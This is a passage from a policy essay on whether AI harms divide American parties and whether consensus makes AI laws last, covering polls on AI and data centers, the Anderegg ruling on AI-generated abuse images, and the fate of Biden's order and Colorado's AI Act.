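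Hosting sites could limit that circulation. Britain's ban on adapting or distributing models designed for abuse already distinguishes them from general-purpose models, and a law could require hosts to remove them when notified, much as the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images. Some hosts have gone further without such a requirement. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai stopped hosting models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Defenders of open weights could accept a narrow duty to remove models designed for abuse, since developers would remain free to publish. They would have more reason to resist a duty to predict how strangers might misuse a general-purpose model, because cautious hosts would then remove many lawful models.

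## Can an AI harm move from one class to the other?

Stokes thought a valence issue becomes a position issue when a party with a real following adopts the opposite goal. Parties seldom do that openly. More often they start to disagree about how to reach the goal, or about whether the problem exists, and many of their voters follow. A similar split has begun to form over AI companies and the president's handling of AI. It is much smaller on the harms themselves, and voters of both parties lean the same way on data centers.

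### How an issue becomes partisan

The best-known account of this process is *Issue Evolution* (1989), in which the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson explain how race came to divide the American parties. Republican senators were more united than Democrats in support of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, with 27 of 33 Republicans voting for it and 46 of 67 Democrats. But Barry Goldwater, one of the six Republicans who voted no, became the party's presidential nominee a month later. Carmines and Stimson argued that the parties' leaders moved apart first, followed by their activists. Ordinary voters then noticed the difference, and over the following years more of them chose a party based on it.

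The comparison with evolution fits partly because many issues compete for attention and most die out before they change who belongs to which party. AI was still a small issue in July 2026, when 2% of voters in Puck's poll named it as the biggest issue facing the country.

In an earlier article, Carmines and Stimson had separated "easy" issues from "hard" ones. An easy issue is symbolic, concerns ends more than means and has been around for years, so people can respond with a gut feeling. Most disputes over AI are hard in this sense. Few people, for example, have a gut feeling about whether an outside auditor should test a model before its release.

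Eric Schickler disputes the view that national leaders go first. In *Racial Realignment* (2016), he found that Democratic voters and state parties outside the South were already moving towards civil rights in the 1930s and 1940s, long before the national leaders took clear sides. If he is right, a split among leaders can be a late sign of division as well as a cause of it.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how elite cues reach voters. People who follow politics closely hear the most messages, but they also recognize and reject those from the other side. When both parties' leaders agree, attentive Democrats and Republicans tend to agree too. When the leaders split, attentive voters move furthest apart, and people who pay little attention hardly move. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), which reviews research on elite cues, notes that cues are more effective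 when an issue is complex or people know little about it. That is compatible with Zaller's account, since people have to hear a cue to be influenced by it, but it influences them most when they have few other facts to go on.

Experiments confirm that party cues can be powerful. In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a proposed welfare policy. Liberals normally preferred a generous policy and conservatives a strict one, but students who were told which party backed the proposal largely followed their party, whatever the proposal contained. The political scientist John Bullock found a weaker effect in 2011. When he gave people a fair amount of detail about a policy, the detail influenced them at least as much as the party label, but voters seldom have that much detail about AI bills.

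Cues from party leaders may already be shaping opinion on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor moderating AI, for example to make it safer or less biased. This matches what those parties' leaders say. But the same pattern would appear if people who already favored moderating AI were more likely to choose those parties.

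### Climate change and lynching

Climate change went from broad agreement to a deep partisan split. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty without a roll call. In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun, and about half of each party said yes. By 2008 the figures were about 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans, according to the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright. The partisan gap had grown from a few points to about 34. Most of that growth came from Democrats, whose share rose by roughly 25 points, while the Republican share fell by fewer than ten. Republican belief dropped further over the next two years. In 2009 a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed the House by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor.

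Leaders seem to have contributed to this split by supporting action as well as by opposing it. In late 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for a new climate treaty. Jon Krosnick and colleagues interviewed people before and after the campaign and found that strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view, while strong Republicans had not. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) studied decades of news coverage and concluded that Republican voters had grown skeptical largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. A Democrat who made AI safety her signature cause might therefore lose the support of Republicans who had agreed with her.

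People in the climate dispute disagreed about whether the planet was warming and how much they should pay to stop it, but nobody campaigned for a hotter planet. The nearest equivalent among AI harms is the risk of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, which Trump called a hoax in September 2026. In Politico's poll that week, Harris voters were only 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate danger, so belief in the danger had not split by party as belief in global warming did.

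An issue can also move the other way, from position to valence, though usually more slowly. In January 1922 the House passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime. Most Republicans voted for it and most Democrats against it, and southern Democrats then blocked it in the Senate. Many opponents said that they deplored lynching but that punishing murder was a job for the states. A century later, after about 200 failed bills, the House passed the Emmett Till Antilynching Act by 422 votes to 3, and the Senate passed it without objection.

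Thomas Massie, one of the three opponents, again made the argument about states' powers, and he later voted against the Take It Down Act. But by 2022 no party depended on voters who tolerated lynching, so the argument attracted almost nobody. No party has ever depended on voters who tolerate AI-generated CSAM.

### Have the parties moved on AI?

In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had risen steadily since 2021, when it was 31%.

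Democrats may now be more worried about AI than Republicans. Navigator's October 2026 poll found more anxiety among Democrats, while Pew found more among Republicans in 2023, but the two pollsters asked different questions.

The change of president in January 2025 probably explains part of this. Republicans worried more while Biden was in office and less once Trump was promoting AI. It can't explain all of it, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a president of their own party.

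Trust in regulators depends more obviously on who is in charge. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Anderson and Bishop point out that Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country.

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of highly visible companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans also rated Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok higher than Democrats did, by a growing margin. The gap for Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, was one point.

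Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies, with hardly any partisan gap, so Democrats must think fairly well of it. And 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The newspaper's claim that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies therefore goes too far.

Pew's finding that the parties were equally concerned and Harris's finding that they were drifting apart can both be true, because Pew asked about AI and Harris asked about companies. A Democrat and a Republican may be equally uneasy about AI in daily life, while the Democrat dislikes OpenAI for its closeness to Trump and the Republican sees it as an American champion against China. The list of companies fits this explanation. X and TikTok are best known as social networks, and concern about AI can't easily explain why Republicans have warmed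 to them. Anthropic was the one AI company that Trump was publicly attacking in early 2026. Pew's survey was also about a year older, so the parties may have moved apart between the two surveys.

### Do political messages about AI divide people?

These polls do not show what would happen if politicians campaigned on AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preregistered survey experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

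Each respondent was randomly assigned to receive one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

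Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or took away.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

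The statements changed people's views on policy in the expected directions, but none of them made respondents overall significantly more willing to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is a little too broad, because the pessimistic statement did not reduce signing. Among people over 65, it increased willingness to sign by almost seven points. The reductions were also statistically significant only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness by about five points. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but about 3% did.

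Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements reduced polarization, by which they mean the share of signers who choose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one, not the partisan gap. Out of 1,000 people who read no statement, about 170 chose the pessimistic petition, 160 the balanced one and 120 the optimistic one. Out of 1,000 who read the balanced statement, about 156 chose the pessimistic petition, 173 the balanced one and 86 the optimistic one. The balanced petition's share of signers therefore rose from 36% to 42%, mainly because fewer people chose the optimistic petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on polarization.

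The statements tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement mostly affected pessimists, and the pessimistic statement mostly affected optimists. But when 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey about two months later, their policy preferences no longer depended on what they had read.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues expect AI to become more divisive. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through the polling firm YouGov, asking whether AI would replace workers or help them and how it would affect wages, hiring and prices. They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by patterns in their answers instead of by traits such as age or income. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups. "Complementers" think AI will enhance workers' abilities, and "Substituters" think it will replace them.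 "Skeptics" doubt AI's promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect.

Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. According to the abstract of *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people's beliefs about AI's winners and losers were already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the researchers think politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

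It is less clear which party would gain. In the United States, Republicans are more in favor of limiting immigration, and Democrats are more in favor of taxing and regulating business. Substituters tend to favor all three, so a politician from either party could try to win them over.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that AI may escape the polarization that followed earlier economic shocks, whereas Borwein and colleagues think divisions over AI already exist. The survey dates do not explain the disagreement very well, since the surveys were less than a year apart and both came before Trump's second term. The choice of countries does not explain it well either, because both teams studied the United States, where the statements reduced signing most.

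Most of the conflict arises because the two teams measured different outcomes. One measured whether people's beliefs about AI correlated with their politics, and the other measured whether a message pushed people towards an extreme petition. Democrats and Republicans can hold different beliefs about AI even if a politician's speech makes some of them less sure of those beliefs.

The fictitious politician in the experiment belonged to no party, so respondents had no cue about which side was theirs. The experiment shows how people react to arguments about AI without a party label, but a speech by Trump might have divided them. The YouGov survey shows that beliefs and politics were correlated in 2023, but not that a politician had caused this or could strengthen it. Magistro plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, partly to find out whether beliefs shift differently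 in the two parties, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls in September 2026 disagreed about which party voters preferred on AI, which suggests that neither party owned the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats "a significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters. On September 29, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

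The wording probably explains little of the difference between the Times and Quinnipiac polls, since one asked which party voters trusted more to handle AI and the other asked which party could do a better job of handling it. Democrats got almost the same share in both, but Republicans did 13 points worse in the Quinnipiac poll, in which 13% of voters volunteered that there was no difference between the parties and 16% gave no opinion. The Democrats' lead in that poll therefore came more from a low Republican share than from unusually strong support for Democrats.

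Rasmussen's survey also asked whether the government needed to regulate AI or should leave it to the free market, and 64% chose regulation. If voters answered that question first, they may have been thinking about regulation when they chose a party, which would probably help Democrats.

Timing may have mattered too. The Times published its poll the day after Trump's "hoax" post, so most of its interviews probably took place before the post. Rasmussen began interviewing two days after the post. This timing would fit a fall in trust in Republicans, but three polls by three different organizations are not enough to establish one.

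Even Quinnipiac's figures don't show that Democrats own the issue. Their 13-point lead on AI was about the same as their 12-point lead overall, since the same voters preferred a Democratic House by 51% to 39%. On health care, which Egan lists as an issue Democrats own, they led by 24 points. The share of voters with no opinion was also much higher for AI than for the other six issues in the poll, where it was 4% to 6%.

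### Jobs and data centers

About seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt their own wages or career opportunities, a modest partisan gap. Almost everyone wants people to keep good jobs, so any split is likely to be over how to achieve that. Disclosure is popular here too, with Toscano and Stone reporting that 76% of voters wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

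Republican politicians could take either side on jobs. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by public figures without saying who had made them. They found that 44% agreed with Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man", while 35% agreed with a call by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, to remove red tape to help American companies win. These voters were responding to the arguments alone, but in an actual campaign by Hawley they would also know his party.

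Democrats have a geographical reason to act. A Brookings Institution analysis reported in Fortune (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs are concentrated in places that lean Democratic. Anxiety about AI is concentrated there too. Some Democrats have made the issue central to their campaigns. But if voters there decide that nobody has protected their jobs, the local officials they blame will mostly be Democrats.

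Data centers are the best test so far of how voters react when AI has visible local downsides. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, while support fell from 33% to 27%. The share on neither side therefore dropped from 25% to 10%, so people who had not made up their minds probably account for much of the new opposition.

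In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) asked about a data center in the respondent's own community. Overall, 65% were opposed and 11% in favor. Republicans were less opposed than Democrats but still rejected one by 52% to 18%. Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were against it by 42% to 25%. Opponents' reasons included the use of natural resources, disruption to the area, utility bills and distrust of the industry.

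On November 3, voters in both Republican and Democratic areas decided local ballot measures that would restrict data centers. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results overstate national opposition, because people are most likely to put a measure on the ballot where they are already angry about a project. But polls had found the same opposition, and unlike a poll response, a vote could stop or limit construction.

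Trump wants the country to build AI quickly, but most Republicans do not favor data centers, and neither do most MAGA supporters. MAGA supporters are more open to them than other Republicans, which suggests that Trump's position has some effect or that the movement attracts people who already liked AI. Data centers are closer to an easy issue than AI audits are, because people can decide without a party leader's guidance whether they want a large industrial building nearby or a higher electricity bill.

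However, people can oppose a local project without opposing AI. A Republican can want the United States to lead in AI and still want the data center to go to another town. Most people in both parties agree on the local question. A vote on national building targets would force Republicans to choose between a goal they share with Trump and keeping data centers out of their towns, and the parties might then divide more sharply.

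### Are party leaders taking sides?

For years, party leaders gave voters few cues about AI. Battiston and colleagues examined Facebook posts by party leaders in the United States, Germany and Italy from 2020 onward, along with recent party platforms, and found that AI and automation were not prominent in either. They suggest that politicians were waiting to see who would win and lose from the technology before choosing a side.

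Trump has since become much more vocal. In September 2026, Rothschild described Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and said that other Republicans had taken more nuanced positions. Democrats stressed the urgency of AI but were "all over the map" about what to do. Some wanted to pause data center construction. Leaders of both parties were struggling with the centers' unpopularity.

Most Republicans in *Trump and AI* put safety first, but 42% thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. Among Democrats, 4% approved of his handling of AI and 86% disapproved. If Democratic leaders turn AI into an argument about Trump, they can easily unite their own voters, but they may give Republicans a reason to defend policies that many of them now doubt.

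Trump has given his supporters inconsistent cues, first with his "hoax" post and then with the safety accord he signed two weeks later. Clearer cues may come if the new Congress holds floor votes on frontier AI, because Republicans would have to vote for or against particular rules. Activists and donors in both parties could then use those votes to decide whom to support.

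## Does consensus produce laws that last?

Agreement between the parties helps a bill pass, but it gives the resulting law almost no protection in court. Agreement probably helps a law survive a change of government, although survival also depends heavily on whether the rule is a statute or only a president's order. Enforcement depends more on staff and money than on how many legislators voted for the law.

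For governance to last, a law must be enacted, survive both court challenges and a change of government, and be enforced. A lopsided vote, such as the 409 to 2 vote for the Take It Down Act, is direct evidence only about enactment.

### What makes laws last in general?

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed domestic programs Congress had created since 1971 and found that later Congresses commonly restructured or ended them. Programs were most at risk when the party makeup of the sitting Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

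Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that programs are most vulnerable in their first ten years. In that period, a program has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing form. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programs would have ended or changed form after a decade.

If a program is in danger mainly when the other party gains seats, one that both parties want should be safer. But a well-known finding by Maltzman and Shipan (2008) seems to point the other way. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, they examined why Congress soon amends some significant laws and leaves others alone. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. A unified coalition can write what it wants and protect it against later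 changes. Divided government and ideological distance between the House and Senate at the time of enactment also affected whether a law was soon amended.

But a diverse coalition can form without a consensus. Suppose 90 senators vote for each of two bills. On the first, all 90 want the same rule. On the second, 45 want a strict rule, 45 want a loose one, and they settle on something in between. Each half of the second coalition has a reason to reopen the bargain as soon as it is stronger. Maltzman and Shipan's result fits that kind of compromise better than a valence issue. They also count any significant amendment, including one that strengthens the law, so a law that scores badly on their measure may be doing well.

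Maltzman and Shipan's finding is more worrying for frontier AI than for the Take It Down Act, which passed when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers. Anything the next Congress enacts on frontier models will be a bargain between Democratic majorities and Trump, and Maltzman and Shipan would expect a law passed that way to be least stable.

A big majority does little to guarantee that a law will last. In 1988, for example, Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for the elderly, to cover catastrophic medical costs. The final bill passed the House by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11. Better-off retirees then learned that they would pay a surtax for benefits many of them already had, and after furious protests Congress repealed most of the law the next year. The protesters objected to who was paying, not to protecting old people from ruinous bills.

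Airline deregulation passed by even larger majorities in 1978, and it has lasted. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik attributes such differences to what a reform does to organized groups after it passes. Deregulation let new airlines in, forced the old ones to reorganize or fail, and led to the closing of the agency that had set fares. Soon hardly anyone could restore the old system or had much to gain from it. The Medicare law angered a large group of people and created few committed defenders. On this view, broad support at passage is a poor guide to whether a law will survive. It is more useful to ask whether the people who benefit from the rule or the people it burdens will be better organized in five years.

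### Why an unopposed bill can still fail to pass

Most bills that become law have support from both parties. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee examined votes on all federal laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind them were nearly as bipartisan in recent years as in the 1970s, even though the parties had become much more disciplined. Because the study covers only enacted laws, it cannot show how many bills with broad support never became law.

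The DEFIANCE Act has passed the Senate twice without objection but has not become law. It would let people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them without consent, for damages of at least $150,000. The Senate first passed it in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and the bill lapsed. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, soon after the Grok scandal, but the House had still not voted by late November. The bill will lapse again if the House does not vote before the current Congress ends in early January.

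A shortage of votes is an unlikely explanation. House leaders could bring up the bill under the expedited procedure they used for the KIDS Act, which requires a two-thirds vote, and it is very unlikely that more than a third of members would vote against letting deepfake victims sue.

A bill can get low priority because nobody opposes it. A party gains from passing a bill if voters give it more credit than they give the other party, but the parties share the credit for a bill that everyone supports. Neither party loses much if such a bill fails, because no member has voted against it and voters can't tell whom to blame. Campaign groups raise money from political fights, reporters write about them, and leaders spend their time on them. An unopposed bill therefore needs a powerful supporter who wants it passed soon, as the Take It Down Act had in the First Lady.

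Some House members may quietly oppose the bill, which they can do as long as it never comes to a vote. They may share the worries about free speech and false accusations that critics raised about the Take It Down Act, or may simply dislike giving people new grounds to sue. A lack of public opposition is therefore weaker evidence of agreement in a chamber that hasn't voted than in one that has.

### United States v. Anderegg

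AI-generated sexual images of children are the harm people agree on most, but the clearest defeat in court has also come in a case about them. On August 25, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene AI-generated images of children in his own home, because the children did not exist.

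In his 2026 opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge John Lee recounts that the case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be generated abuse images. According to the government, the user also told the child he had made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion. Police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. He had allegedly installed the model on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic images of young children. The government concedes that the images behind the charges do not depict a real child and cannot be linked to one.

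Prosecutors brought four charges: producing the images, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed that dismissal and lost. The other three charges still stand.

The possession charge rested on the PROTECT Act, a narrower law that Congress passed in 2003, a year after the Supreme Court struck down parts of its earlier one. The Senate passed the new law by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 400 to 25. The provision behind the charge covers pictures of any kind, including computer-generated ones, even if the child shown does not exist. To stay within the Constitution, Congress limited the provision to obscene images. A work is legally obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks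 serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Three Supreme Court decisions determined the outcome.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity in general but may not punish someone merely for having it at home.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court made an exception for images of real children. Ohio was trying to protect the victims, not control what Osborne thought. Each picture is a lasting record of a child's abuse, and punishing possession reduces demand for more.

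In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the justices refused to extend that reasoning to virtual images because, unlike photographs of real abuse, such images were made without abusing a child. The law they struck down also covered images that were not obscene.

Neither decision clearly covered Anderegg's images. They were allegedly obscene, unlike much of the material protected by the 2002 case, but they had no victim of the kind that mattered in *Osborne*. The table shows how federal law now treats each kind of image in the three states.

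| Kind of image | Distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | Crime | Crime, under *Osborne* |
| Shows no real child, and is obscene | Crime | Protected, under *Stanley* and *Anderegg* |
| Shows no real child, and is not obscene | Protected, under *Free Speech Coalition* | Protected, under *Free Speech Coalition* |

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, so the case concerned interstate commerce as well as his home. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene images of adults, but the judges said the decision had depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

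That left the question of whether obscene virtual images are dangerous enough to justify an exception like the one in *Osborne*. The full text, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces, goes through four arguments for one:

- Offenders could use the images to groom children.
- Looking at them could make sex with children seem normal.
- A ban would help to shrink the market for real abuse images.
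- Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that any image shows a real child, and they send investigators looking for children who don't exist.

The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. On the market, for example, it reasoned that if fakes were a perfect substitute, few people would risk prison by abusing a child to make real images. On proof, it held that the government may not ban lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute. The appeals judges had "some misgivings" about applying that decision to today's technology, but lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's decisions even when they doubt them.

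After the 2002 decision, the government's one opening was to show a much stronger and more direct link between virtual images and child abuse. Prosecutors made little effort to do so. The judges compared the new brief with the earlier one and found the same arguments restated. They also looked at some research themselves and called it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the United States Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside their offense. This does not show that the images caused the conduct, since people already inclined to abuse children are also more likely to want the images.

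Lee added a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance when a suitable case arises. He recalled Justice Thomas's suggestion in 2002 that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that images showed real children, the government might be entitled to ban some narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Lee also pointed to an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found abuse images in data used to train image models, so demand for generated images might create demand for real ones to train on. That would make the reasoning about markets in *Osborne* relevant again.

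This is probably the government's most promising argument, but it would need evidence. A man who already has a trained model on his laptop doesn't need new photographs to generate another thousand pictures. The link would be stronger if prosecutors could show that people who build models for abuse collect real images to improve them.

The ruling leaves the 2003 law in place and decides only how it applies to what Anderegg kept at home. It does not settle whether he could be punished for making the images there, because the production charge was not part of the appeal. But possession charges are useful to prosecutors, who need only find the files and may have trouble proving who made an image or whether anyone shared it. State bans on possessing wholly synthetic images face the same objection, because the First Amendment also limits the states.

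Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, published by the American Enterprise Institute on November 10, argued that the ruling shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law for generative AI. Eddie Seaton had already asked the Court that March to hear his case. A court in another circuit had convicted him under the same statute over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), stressed that the drawing showed no real or real-looking person. Seaton was charged with possession with intent to distribute, so *Anderegg* would not directly help him.

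The 98 votes in the Senate made no difference to any of this, because constitutional rights exist partly to stop large majorities from punishing what they hate. Consensus might even make a law more vulnerable, because when nobody opposes a bill, legislators have little reason to look for its constitutional flaws. Here, though, Congress learned from its defeat in 2002. It limited the new law to obscene images, which has let prosecutors keep three of their four charges against Anderegg.

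### When the other party takes over

President Biden signed his main executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and it gave federal agencies many other tasks. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

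The type of legal instrument is as good an explanation for this as political disagreement. A president can cancel an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A voluntary pledge is weaker still, because companies can abandon it without any law being repealed. Seven AI companies promised Biden in July 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models, and no official could have punished them for stopping. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness.

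The effect of consensus on how long a rule lasts is also hard to separate from the effect of the rule's legal form, because presidents tend to issue executive orders on subjects where Congress won't pass a law. Contested rules therefore often take the form that is easiest to undo.

A few cases help to distinguish the two. In December 2020, shortly before leaving office, Trump ordered federal agencies to list the ways they used AI and to follow a set of principles. Biden left that order in force, Congress wrote the listing requirement into a statute in 2022, and agencies kept publishing the lists after Trump returned. So an executive order can survive a change of party if the other side does not object to it. This one also placed no burden on anyone outside the government.

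Colorado shows that a contested statute can fail even when the same party stays in power. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered software that helps make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used such software would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how to revise it, so in a special session in August 2025 they only postponed it to the end of June 2026.

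In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. In May, before the act had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people when software helps make a decision about them, and to explain decisions that go against them. Democrats controlled the state throughout. The new law resembles the disclosure rules that both parties had accepted in Idaho and Illinois much more than the original act did.

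Patashnik's account fits Colorado well. The companies that would have to comply were organized and knew what the act would cost them. Most of the people it was meant to protect did not know that software had ever judged them, so few defended it.

Agreement helped the prosecution of Anderegg survive a change of government. In May 2024, when the Justice Department announced the charges, Biden's deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". A year later, although the Trump administration was reversing Biden's AI policy, its Justice Department filed a brief asking the appeals court to restore the one charge the department had lost. The same agreement protected state laws on child safety, which Trump exempted from his order against other state AI laws.

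The uncontested order and the agreed statute both survived. The contested order did not, and the contested statute was replaced before it took effect. This suggests consensus matters even when the instrument is the same, but four cases chosen because they are well known can't prove it.

### Enforcement

Consensus about a harm does not fund enforcement. The police found Anderegg because federal law requires online companies to report suspected abuse material to NCMEC, and Meta did. NCMEC, the reporting system and the specialist investigators all existed before anyone could generate abuse images at home with AI. They were the result of several decades of agreement about abuse images, and were already available for enforcing the new offense.

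The platform rules in the Take It Down Act have no such head start, and the FTC had apparently announced no case under them by early December. Federal rules on frontier models could build on the Commerce Department office that already tests advanced models, but Congress would have to give that office new powers, or create a new regulator, before anyone could enforce the rules.

New York City's law on hiring software shows how a law can survive and still do little. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who rely on such software to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some did not use such software and employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether theirs is covered. But the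 city's own checks were not thorough. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while his auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

Algorithmic discrimination divides the parties nationally, but that alone does not explain the weaknesses of New York's law, which the council passed easily. The law's coverage is vague, and the agency enforcing it mostly waited for complaints. A rejected applicant cannot complain about an audit she has never heard of, whereas someone who finds a naked picture of herself online knows that something is wrong. This difference may matter more for enforcement than how many people agree with the rule.

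### The cases compared

| Rule | Class | Enacted | Courts | Change of government | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 ban on obscene images of children, real or invented | Valence | Yes | Survived in part | Survived several | Active |
| Take It Down Act | Valence | Yes | Little tested | Not yet faced | Prosecutions, but no announced FTC case |
| DEFIANCE Act | Valence | Senate only | – | – | – |
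| Kids Online Safety Act | Agreed end, disputed means | No | – | – | – |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Agreed end, disputed means | Yes, in softened form | Little tested | Not yet faced | Too early to judge |
| Biden's 2023 order | Agreed end, disputed means | Issued without Congress | Little tested | Revoked | Under 15 months |
| New York City's hiring law | Position | Yes | Little tested | Survived | Weak |
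| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Position | Yes | Challenged | Replaced without one | Never took effect |

The rules on valence issues have done somewhat better, but the comparison is weak. The only one that has clearly passed all four steps, with a loss in court along the way, is 23 years old, and no rule on a contested AI harm has had that much time. The cases also differ in legal instrument, level of government and how much they require of companies, any of which could explain the pattern. They are not a random sample either, because every row of the table leaves out bills that nobody noticed.

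The Take It Down Act has survived its first 18 months intact, but this is hardly any evidence that consensus protected it. At the rates Patashnik quotes, a new federal program has about a 93% chance of doing the same. A better test will come when a Democratic president takes over the FTC, or when a large platform challenges a fine.

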